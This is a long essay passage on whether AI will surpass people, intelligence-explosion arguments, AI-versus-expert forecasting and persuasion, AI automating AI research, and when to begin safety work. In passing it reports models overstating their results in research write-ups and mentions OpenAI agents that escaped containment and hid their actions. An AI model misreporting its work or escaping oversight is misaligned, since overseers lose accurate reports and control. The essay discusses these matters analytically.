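Some critics think the idea of going beyond human intelligence is confused. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, which few people could do, but nobody thinks squirrels are smarter than people.

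The AI researcher François Chollet makes a related argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He thinks every kind of intelligence is specialised for particular problems and surroundings, and that most human ability lies outside the brain, in language, books, tools and institutions. In his view, a person who grew up alone in a forest would not invent much, despite having a normal brain.

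In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings, matters more than intelligence. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better technology. Since AI is another technology people can use, Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which it is more intelligent than people who use it.

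Kelly is probably right that there is no single scale, but the argument for superhuman machines doesn't depend on one. If a machine is better than every person at programming, biology, strategy and persuasion, it matters little whether anyone can combine those abilities into a single number. The machine could also be extremely dangerous even if it were worse than a squirrel at finding nuts. Chalmers makes a similar reply to Daniel Dennett, who worries that any human measure of intelligence will be biased towards human concerns. Such a measure would at least track abilities people care about.

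Chollet's point about civilisation is a good reason not to expect an isolated machine to achieve extraordinary things, but AI systems can already use most of the books, software and scientific results that people use.

The comparison with people who have AI's help is less convincing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention chess, where a human working with a computer can hardly do better than accept the computer's moves. They expect such cases to be rare. They may be right, but this is a claim about particular tasks, and people can test it.

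### Tasks with a ceiling

Some tasks leave no room to improve on human performance. A careful child can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better than draw with her. Narayanan and Kapoor think many real tasks have a similar limit because randomness in the events themselves causes what they call irreducible error.

Suppose the best available evidence gives a candidate a 70 percent chance of winning an election. Forecasters often measure accuracy by squaring the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, so lower scores are better. Someone who always says 70 percent in such cases will average 0.21, and someone who says 60 percent will average 0.22. No forecaster with the same evidence, however intelligent, can expect to beat 0.21.

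But the ceiling depends on the evidence. A forecaster who had read every local newspaper might know that the real chance was 90 percent, and could expect a score of 0.09. So the important question is how much useful evidence people miss, and thinking about randomness in general won't answer it.

Narayanan and Kapoor deserve credit for making specific predictions. They say AI won't be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", particularly teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

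### Professional forecasters against bots

The forecasting site Metaculus has been comparing AI bots with professional forecasters since 2024. It gives both groups the same questions and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. It then combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the best bots into another. In spring 2026 the two teams had 99 questions in common, on subjects including politics, business and science. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

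*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score per question in each tournament. A score of zero means the bots and the professionals did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
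| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is tiny. If the two teams were equally skilled, chance alone would produce a gap at least that big about 94 percent of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equally skilled, because about 99 questions are too few to detect a small difference. In spring, the uncertainty ranged from bots being 4.87 points behind to 2.37 points ahead. Individual professionals also still did well, with nine of the ten beating every bot in spring and four of the ten doing so in summer.

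In summer, a team of all 274 bots did far worse than a team of the ten best, finishing 12.08 points behind the professionals. Most of the added bots were weaker, so this isn't a fair test of what many copies of the best bot could do, but it does show that adding more bots doesn't make up for their lower skill.

Other comparisons point the same way. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, De Neufville (2026) writes that he now thinks the best language models are close to the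 best human forecasters, though a year earlier he thought they couldn't compete. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he has an interest in the outcome. When he wrote in August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions as already falsified or soon to be. This is premature for forecasting, where they predicted that AI wouldn't clearly beat trained people. They should expect a near tie if people are close to the ceiling, but one would also occur if bots were improving quickly and had just caught up. If there is a ceiling, the gap in scores should stay around zero in future tournaments; otherwise, the bots should soon pull ahead.

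### Persuasion

AI has gone further in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from the world championships. The human experts could choose their issues, research them beforehand and practise for hours, and they competed for £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

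Hackenburg and colleagues also looked for the source of the AI's advantage. When they limited the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion* attributes the advantage to how much factual information AI puts into a conversation and how quickly it does so. In Bostrom's terms, this is mostly superiority of speed, not quality. The distinction doesn't matter to the person being persuaded, because real chatbots aren't slowed to human speed.

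These experiments don't strictly falsify Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about getting people to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor had objected in advance to tests in which people give up a £20 bonus, since people often give to charity voluntarily. Persuading someone to reveal a password or hand over their savings would be a better test, but researchers can't ethically do that. Still, the results count against the broader idea behind the prediction, that trained people are already close to the limit at persuasion, because they evidently aren't in text conversations.

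### Mathematics

Mathematics offers some evidence about the quality of machine thought. De Neufville once doubted that language models could produce insights close to the frontiers of human knowledge, but he says they clearly can now, because they can solve important open problems in mathematics.

A model that solves an open problem usually can't have copied the answer from its training data, because nobody is known to have solved the problem before. The model has therefore gone beyond what people have written down, but not necessarily beyond what they could do. Some open problems have had little attention, and a mathematician who chose the approach may have done much of the work.

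Mathematics is also close to an ideal subject for AI because it requires no laboratory and a computer can check the result, so a machine that is superhuman at proving theorems might still be mediocre at running a hospital.

### Machines that design machines

In the argument so far, human engineers could make all the improvements. Good's intelligence explosion adds the idea that machines will take over this work, with each generation designing a better one.

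Chalmers turns this into an argument by induction. He calls the first machine more intelligent than any human AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and supposes that AI₁ is δ times as intelligent as AI₀, where δ is more than 1. The crucial assumption is the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Since AI₀ could create something δ times as intelligent as itself, and AI₁ is a proportionately better designer, AI₁ can do the same by creating AI₂, which creates AI₃, and so on. After *n* generations, intelligence has grown by a factor of at least δⁿ, which eventually passes any level.

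If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, it takes 49 generations to reach 100 times the starting level. That would take about half a century at one generation a year, or four years at one a month. The thesis only has to hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

Chalmers admits that returns might diminish. In his example, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then a 2.5 percent gain, and so on. The total after three generations is

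1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 ≈ 1.18

so the machines are 18 percent more intelligent than at the start. They never get beyond about 21 percent, however many generations follow. If each gain is nine-tenths of the last one instead of half, they level off at about 2.65 times the starting level. So a fairly small departure from the proportionality thesis is enough to prevent an explosion.

Chalmers doubts that returns will diminish this quickly. He thinks that a 10 percent increase in ability would lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and that small differences between designers can greatly affect what they design. Turing's abilities were only somewhat greater than an average person's, he says, but Turing could design a computer, while the average person could design nothing of importance.

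Chalmers also restates the argument for people who don't believe in a single thing called intelligence. This version needs only some ability, such as programming, that makes a system better at creating systems with the same ability. Other abilities will grow too if they depend on that one. Scientific skill might well improve along with programming, but Chalmers is less confident about the capacity to be happy. This answers Kelly but leaves open whether a machine brilliant at writing software will also become good at war or politics.

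A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences parodied Good's argument. Suppose we trained a superteacher who was better than any existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". This sounds absurd partly because being taught by someone 10 percent better doesn't make you a 10 percent better teacher. Pupils' brains also limit what they can learn. AI designers have an advantage over teachers because they can change the machine itself, but the parody shows that Good's argument can't succeed on logic alone and needs evidence that the returns are large enough.

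### Thorstad's objections

Chalmers was disappointed that none of the 26 replies to his original article focused on the proportionality thesis. The philosopher David Thorstad has since examined it much more closely. Thorstad grants that AI may approach human intelligence, but thinks defenders of an intelligence explosion have badly underestimated how hard it is to sustain rapid growth.

Thorstad objects that the Turing example describes a single moment at the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Fast growth early on is poor evidence that growth will stay fast. For example, world population had been growing faster and faster by 1960, and a well-known model from that year implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The Turing example also confuses intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they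 didn't design computers.

Thorstad then argues that good ideas become harder to find, much as the last fish in a pond are the hardest to catch. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep computer chips improving at their usual pace rose by a factor of 18. Thorstad says AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the difficulty comes from the subject rather than from who is studying it.

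He is probably right that improvements will get harder, but progress may not slow, because the number and quality of researchers may also increase. Suppose that research effort doubles whenever AI's ability doubles, and that the first doubling takes a year. The time for ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase, then depends on how quickly the work gets harder.

| Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
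|---|---|
| The same | 2 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 3.8 years |
| Twice as much | 10 years |
| 3 times as much | 113 years |

Progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice the effort of the one before, and slows down if it takes more. Thorstad's figures for chips cover about 21 doublings and imply that each took roughly 14 percent more effort than the last. Good ideas were getting harder to find, but by that standard far too slowly to prevent an explosion.

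The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that effort doubles whenever ability doubles. Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks challenges this assumption, because research also needs chips, electricity and time to run experiments, and a shortage of any one of these can slow all of the research. For example, a thousand brilliant researchers sharing one small computer would spend most of their time waiting to use it.

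Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows more slowly than computing power. In chess and Go, exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in Elo rating, the standard measure of a player's strength. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against the same opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers warns that people can make growth appear or disappear by changing the scale. Thorstad has a stronger case in weather forecasting, where computing power has also grown exponentially but forecasts have improved only at a steady rate.

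Bostrom's model makes the strongest claim that Thorstad criticizes. In it, AI's intelligence doubles in seven and a half months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and would become infinite at 18 months. This requires improvements to get easier as AI gets more intelligent, and Thorstad shows that the history of computer chips doesn't support that. His criticism is weaker against Chalmers, who expects superintelligence within decades of AI+, because, as Thorstad notes, something that doubles every two years still grows a thousandfold in twenty.

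### AI doing AI research

In 2026 AI was already doing a fair amount of AI research, which made these arguments easier to assess. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted in 2025 that AI development relied heavily on AI. METR thought AI's help was probably the main reason that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before.

Bottlenecks could explain why machines that work so quickly might only double the pace. If half of a job becomes a hundred times faster and the other half doesn't change, the whole job gets done about twice as fast.

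OpenAI's agents help much more with some tasks than with others. In October, they succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users, according to *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026).

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

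In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI tested the hardest part of the job, inventing a new method. It asked two models to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had prior exposure to the human method.

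Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (2026) is more encouraging for people who expect an intelligence explosion. Claude Opus 5.5 chose which experiments to run on eight AI research tasks, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by 24 human experts. Computing power for experiments is one of the most likely bottlenecks to an explosion, and choosing better experiments produces more progress from the same chips.

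AI is therefore speeding up AI research, but nobody has yet observed the self-sustaining process that Good described. People still choose most of the goals, check the work and supply many of the new ideas. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to keep increasing gradually, with no single moment when machines begin to improve themselves. They also warn that more research can mean less originality, because new ideas are less likely to displace established ones in fields that publish a great many papers, and AI could increase that number further. The evidence so far fits a gradual increase, which can still lead to very fast progress if each improvement makes the next one easier.

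### Going beyond people without an explosion

Harris says that machines smarter than people will begin to improve themselves, but his argument that such machines will exist doesn't depend on this. AlphaGo Zero became far better than people at Go without designing a successor, and chess programs passed the world champion because human programmers kept improving them. The extension premise requires only this kind of progress. If human engineers can build a machine as good as an average person, they can probably build one better than the best person.

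In Chalmers's case of diminishing returns, machines start at the human level and still finish about 21 percent above it. They might never become superintelligent by his definition, but their makers could still run them quickly and in enormous numbers. Thorstad's objections also allow for machines somewhat above the human level. He says that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. He is much more doubtful about machines that are many orders of magnitude beyond us.

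Narayanan and Kapoor would add that ability isn't the same as power. In a later guide, AI as Normal Technology, they argue that many limits on what AI can do lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. A very intelligent machine may still need permission to use a laboratory, or money to buy one. This is a good reason to doubt that the first superhuman machine will take over the world almost immediately, but not a reason to think that machines will never surpass people.

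An intelligence explosion would affect how far machines go beyond people, how quickly, and how much warning anyone gets. But Harris's prediction could come true without one. AI might overtake the best people at one ability after another over thirty years, with human engineers making every improvement.

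## From eventual arrival to preparing now

Even if machines will one day be more intelligent than people, it doesn't follow that anyone should do anything about it this year. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, but that alone is no reason to start preparing now.

Harris tries to fill the gap by pointing out that nobody knows how long it will take to make such machines safe. The argument still needs two premises that he leaves unstated. In full, it runs:

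1. Machines more intelligent than people will arrive at some point.
2. Preparing for them may take a long time, perhaps longer than people have left.
3. Work done now will bring the end of that preparation closer.
4. The work costs little compared with what it protects.
5. So people should start now.

Ng's remark about Mars was really an attack on premise 3, since he doubted that anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

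### Starting now or in ten years

Let *A* be the number of years until AI arrives, *s* the number of years until serious work begins, and *D* the time the work takes. People will be ready if

*s* + *D* < *A*

Nobody knows *A* or *D*, so people can only estimate the chance of being ready. Suppose *D* is equally likely to be 10, 25 or 40 years.

| AI arrives in | Chance of being ready if work starts now | If it starts in ten years | Cost of waiting |
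|---|---|---|---|
| 15 years | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 30 years | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 60 years | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Waiting ten years to start does no harm if AI arrives in 60 years, because even the longest project would still finish in time. It also does no harm if AI arrives in 5 years, because none of the projects would finish in time even if they started now.

In deciding whether to prepare now, the date of AI's arrival matters to someone who can't rule out either 15 or 60 years. Someone who is sure it will take either 15 or 30 years doesn't need to know which, because starting now adds a third to the chance of being ready in both cases. The exact date is also unnecessary for someone who is sure it will take either 60 or 100 years, since they can wait in both cases.

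That person has to use probabilities. If there is a 20 percent chance that AI arrives in 15 years, a 30 percent chance that it arrives in 30 and a 50 percent chance that it arrives in 60, starting now gives a 77 percent chance of being ready, compared with 60 percent for waiting. Starting now is worth it if it costs less than about a sixth of the value of being ready. If there were only a 3 percent chance that AI arrives in 30 years and a 97 percent chance that it arrives in 60, starting now would add just one percentage point to the chance of being ready, so it would be worth it only if the work cost very little or the stakes were very high.

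The example assumes that preparation is useless unless it is finished. A half-finished safety programme is probably much better than none, which would make waiting harmful for more of the possible arrival dates.

In Harris's own example, making AI safe would take ten years longer than people have, so they would have to slow AI development as well as start now.

### The case for ignoring the date

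Some people who worry about superintelligence say it makes no difference whether it arrives in 5 years or 20, if it arrives within your lifetime or that of someone you care about. Nobody knows how to build a machine smarter than people without endangering everyone, and researchers can start on that problem today. On this view, the danger is the same whether AI arrives during the present boom or after a collapse and ten years of stalled progress.

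This is a convincing reason to take the subject seriously. Many people distrust any forecast that AI will overtake them in a few years but will accept that it could happen by 2080, which is soon enough to affect them or their children.

It is much less helpful for deciding what to do. Someone with 5 years has to work with the kinds of AI system that already exist, while someone with 50 might try to raise human intelligence first and leave the problem to cleverer people. A defender of the view can accept this and say that the date is irrelevant only as a first approximation.

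Another argument relies on a small probability. No known law of nature rules out superintelligence, and recent progress has surprised almost everyone, so even a sceptic should allow a 1 percent chance that it arrives within ten years. A 1 percent chance of a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to justify precautions.

This argument still depends on when superintelligence might arrive. It assumes a 1 percent chance within ten years, which someone certain that superintelligence was 200 years away could reject. But that forecast is very modest, and several of the forecasters mentioned earlier would now put the figure far higher.

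Some rough arithmetic shows what else the argument assumes. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that superintelligence arrives within ten years and a 10 percent chance that it then kills everyone, and that $10 billion of preparation would cut that second chance from 10 percent to 9 percent. The money would buy a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving 8 billion people, or 800,000 lives on average, at a cost of $12,500 each. American government agencies typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so by their standards the preparation would be well worth the money.

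If the same money reduced the danger by only one part in a million, it would save eight lives on average, at more than $1 billion each. So the argument depends at least as much on whether preparation works as on the 1 percent. Some sceptics say it can't work, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist. This objection was serious in 2015 but is much weaker now that researchers can study systems like the OpenAI agents that escaped containment and hid what they were doing.

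People who are persuaded by small probabilities sometimes prepare for the date by which AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving, rather than the median date. In Russell's analogy, the aliens would deserve a reply even if they had only a 10 percent chance of coming.

### Working too early

In his July 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the value of a year of work usually depends on when people do it. The example of three project lengths assumes that the value is always the same. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of another disaster that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Ord says that people are "nearsighted with respect to time", because the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help.

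Ord imagined someone who spends a decade trying to make self-improving AI safer. She might later learn that AI wasn't the biggest danger, that she had worked on the wrong part of it, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

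A discount that steep almost removes the advantage of an early start. Suppose that safety needs 25 years of work, that AI will arrive in 60 years, and that work done more than 20 years before its arrival counts for a tenth as much. Starting now produces the equivalent of 24 years of work and starting in ten years produces 23, so the first decade of effort adds only as much as one year of work in the final 20.

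But Ord thinks some kinds of work are worth more when people do them early:

- **Course setting:** If a field is moving in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more wasted effort.
- **Self-improvement:** A degree is more useful at the start of a career than at the end.
- **Growth:** An hour spent recruiting people to a cause might produce a hundred hours of work later.
- **Serial depth:** Some research has to happen in order, as a builder has to finish one storey before starting the next.

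Ord was least sure about serial depth, the consideration closest to Harris's reasoning. The business examples he knew required a head start of a couple of years at most. He also wanted some specific research done early, because it could show whether the risk was real and attract other researchers to the subject.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) prefers earlier work, all else being equal, because people don't know when they will have to face a risk. For example, research planned for 2040 will be useless if AI arrives in 2035, but research finished in 2030 will be ready whether AI arrives in 2035 or 2040.

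Ord's advice depended heavily on a forecast. He cited a survey in which experts' median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, and concluded that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mainly on growth and course setting, and leaving more of the specialist research for later. That decade is over, and if AI can replace the best human researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, there won't be later decades for the research. In that case, his reasoning supports doing it immediately. "Start now" was reasonable advice in 2014 and still was in 2026, but by then it meant doing technical work instead of recruiting people.

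### What else the money could do

Saving a life for $12,500 looks cheap compared with what American regulations cost per life saved, but charities that distribute malaria nets can do it for about $5,000. On the assumptions above, a donor who counted only present lives should buy nets. If the chance of superintelligence within ten years were 50 percent instead of 1 percent, preparation would save lives for $250 each, far less than nets. So how soon superintelligence might arrive affects whether preparing for it is worth funding.

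Counting future generations strengthens the case for preparing, because extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have come later. Some people think this makes reducing existential risk overwhelmingly important. In *Modelling the value of existential risk reduction*, Ord (2014) presents a simple model in which reducing the risk has large but not overwhelming value, and works out what further assumptions would make that value vast. Premise 4 is therefore plausible, but it needs a separate argument.

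Discounting also makes a distant arrival less urgent. At 3 percent a year, a benefit 15 years away counts for 64 percent of an immediate one, and a benefit 60 years away counts for 17 percent. Discounting is hard to defend if it means caring less about people simply because they will die later. A better reason is that money can grow. Ord notes that funds invested at a few percent a year could buy twice as much labour in two or three decades. A donor who expects AI in 60 years might therefore invest now and pay for research later, but the research must be funded before AI arrives to protect anyone.

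### Whether a later date is safer

The claim that the danger is the same whenever AI arrives conflicts with the reason for preparing. If ten more years of safety work left the danger unchanged, there would be no point in doing the work. The claim makes sense only if it means that AI will be dangerous whenever it arrives, not that it will be equally dangerous.

Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates how much the arrival date matters. He guesses that a superintelligence created in 2022 would have had about a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, lowers that risk by about one percentage point. The risk would then be 45 percent if superintelligence arrived after 5 years and 30 percent if it arrived after 20.

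Both figures are little more than guesses, as McAleese admits. He expects the easiest problems to be solved first, which would slow progress, but he also expects more researchers to join the field and their work to become more relevant as AI gets closer. He assumes these effects roughly cancel out.

Delay also leaves people exposed to other dangers for longer. McAleese uses Bostrom's distinction between state risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, which build up for as long as the world stays vulnerable, and step risks, which come with a single event such as the creation of superintelligence. Using figures from Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese estimates that state risks total about 0.003 percentage points a year, roughly 300 times smaller than the yearly gain from alignment research.

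Other new technologies are a bigger worry, especially engineered diseases. Ord's estimates for these and other man-made dangers add up to about 8 percent over the century, or slightly less than a tenth of a percentage point a year if the risk is spread evenly. A well-aligned superintelligence might prevent such disasters, so delaying it leaves us exposed to them for longer. If McAleese's guess about alignment research is right, a year's delay still removes more than ten times as much risk as it adds. If research reduced the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point a year, the risk removed and the risk added would nearly balance.

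Extra time before AGI arrives helps if people use it well, but it doesn't make AI safer by itself. If funding for safety research disappeared in a slump while chips kept getting cheaper, the danger could grow. McAleese points out that cheap hardware would let more groups build superintelligence, including some that couldn't afford a safety team. A war between great powers could also make cooperation harder.

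### When preparation means delay

Safety research can continue while companies develop AI, but if making AI safe will take longer than the time available, preparing also means delaying AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people would die because of the delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that cured diseases and reversed ageing could prevent most later deaths. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

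His simplest model assumes people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, their risk of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old and stays there, so they can expect to live about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Building it immediately increases life expectancy whenever the chance of disaster is below 97 percent, because 3 percent of 1,400 is about 40. If success would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold falls to 33 percent.

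Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. If they launch superintelligence after *t* years, their expected remaining years of life are

(1 − e^(−*mt*)) / *m* + e^(−*mt*) × (1 − *p*e^(−*rt*)) × 1400

The first part is the time they live while waiting. The second part multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years they would gain. The yearly death rate *m* is 1/40, *p* is the danger of launching today, and *r* measures how quickly safety work reduces it. The best waiting times include these:

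| Yearly fall in the danger | Danger today 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |

The percentages in the first column are relative, so a 10 percent fall reduces a danger of 50 percent to 45 percent. This table has 31 years where Bostrom's has 14.3. A reader who recalculated Bostrom's figure found a mistake, and Bostrom's formula does give 31.

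In the model, launching immediately is the best choice even when there is a 50 percent chance that everyone will die and safety improves by 1 percent a year. Waiting a year would raise the chance of a successful launch from 50 to 50.5 percent, but 2.5 percent of the people who might benefit would die in the meantime. Long waits make sense when the danger is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. Waiting gains too little if safety improves very slowly, and only a short wait is needed if it improves very quickly.

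Bostrom then adds more realistic assumptions, which change the answer a lot. In the same case, discounting future years by 3 percent changes the advice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the advice is to launch immediately again. If people also value each extra year less when they already have many, the wait becomes 4.4 years.

His later models separate the time before AGI exists from a pause between building it and using it widely. He expects safety work to go fastest just after AGI is built, because researchers can then test the system itself and get its help. The best pause is about 16 months if AGI is five years away, the danger starts at 50 percent, and safety improves by 5 percent a year until AGI exists. His slogan for this approach is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The approach rests on much the same idea as Ord's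 nearsightedness, that work close to the event is worth more.

### Objections to Bostrom's model

Bostrom seems to overstate how many people die during a short delay. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population, but his model has 2.5 percent of people dying each year. The model's rate is higher because it spreads deaths evenly over time, when most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now. If the danger starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75 percent in his formula lengthens the wait from 8 months to about 11 years. The correct wait would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, since the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but still many times longer than 8 months.

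The model also counts only the interests of people who already exist, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a commenter recalculated the waiting times for people willing to give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the same 20 percent case, the wait rose from 8 months to 11 years, even with Bostrom's death rate. These people would still expect to live about 1,000 years.

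Even people alive today want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. In the discussion on LessWrong, Jan Kulveit objected that they also want to live in a world they understand, and want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another commenter replied that most people care mainly about their living relatives and friends, citing falling birth rates as evidence that they care little about distant descendants. That may be true, but someone who chooses not to have children can still be horrified by the idea of humanity ending.

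Bostrom answered that he was exploring one moral view among several and would not argue that it was the correct one. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström doesn't think this is good enough. He worries that policymakers will treat the results as advice, and he complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. This is a fair criticism of Bostrom's own analogy, since a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission.

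Other commenters pointed out that superintelligence might not be the only way to live much longer, and that a badly aligned one could do worse things to people than kill them. Bostrom partly addresses the first point by calculating that if medicine reduced death rates to the same low level without superintelligence, the best pause in the five-year case would rise from about 16 months to more than 6 years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a medical breakthrough is. His model also leaves out fates worse than death. Including them would make a risky launch less attractive.

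Bostrom doesn't claim that his models settle what governments should do. He adds that a real pause could backfire by moving AI development into secret military projects, or by coming so early that people refuse to pause again when a pause would help more. These risks are good reasons to design a pause carefully, and they don't depend on his unusual moral assumptions.

Bostrom's argument gives no reason to put off safety research that doesn't slow AI down. In his basic model, if the chance that launching AI would kill everyone starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, the best plan is to wait 9.4 years and launch when the chance is 19 percent. If better research made it fall by 50 percent a year, the best wait would be 3.9 years and the chance at launch about 3 percent. Someone who accepts Bostrom's view of the harms of delay therefore has a strong reason to want that research to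 start early.

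## How well arrival can be predicted, and whether warning signs can replace a date

Whether it is better to start work now or in ten years depends on how likely AI is to arrive in 15 years rather than 60, but people who have tried to estimate those probabilities have a poor record.

### Early dates

In 1965, I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine before 2000, and the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA symposium in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

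In a 1996 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, settled on 2021 as the arrival date. Computers were doubling in speed every two years. He argued that once machines did the research themselves, one doubling would take two years, the next one year and the next six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. He later marked the essay obsolete and stopped endorsing the date.

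Simon, Good and Yudkowsky predicted AI too early. Vinge's forecast runs until 2030 and may still turn out to be right. Chalmers may have made the opposite mistake, since he said in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. The joke that AI is always twenty years away fits forecasts from the 1960s much better than recent ones.

### Asking the researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four large surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

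For AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), Grace and her colleagues randomly assigned respondents to two groups. They asked one group when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked the other about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then when machines could do every occupation. Some people in each group named the years by which the chance of arrival would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, while the rest estimated the chance of arrival within 10, 20 and 50 years.

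The difference in wording accounts for the 69-year gap between the median dates, 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The gap makes little sense, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. Slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain it either, since both groups were told to consider feasibility, not adoption. Perhaps people who have just thought about a particular occupation, such as surgeon, are more aware of its difficult parts.

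People also tend to give later dates when asked how likely AGI is by a given year than when asked for the year by which it reaches a given probability.

The published medians also depend on the analyst's choices. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent supplies only three points, so the analyst has to fit a curve through them and then combine thousands of curves into one. Suppose three researchers put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 90, 20 and 10 percent. The average is 40 percent and the median is 20 percent, and neither is obviously the right summary. For respondents who gave chances only for the next 50 years, a date like 2116 is an extrapolation beyond their answers.

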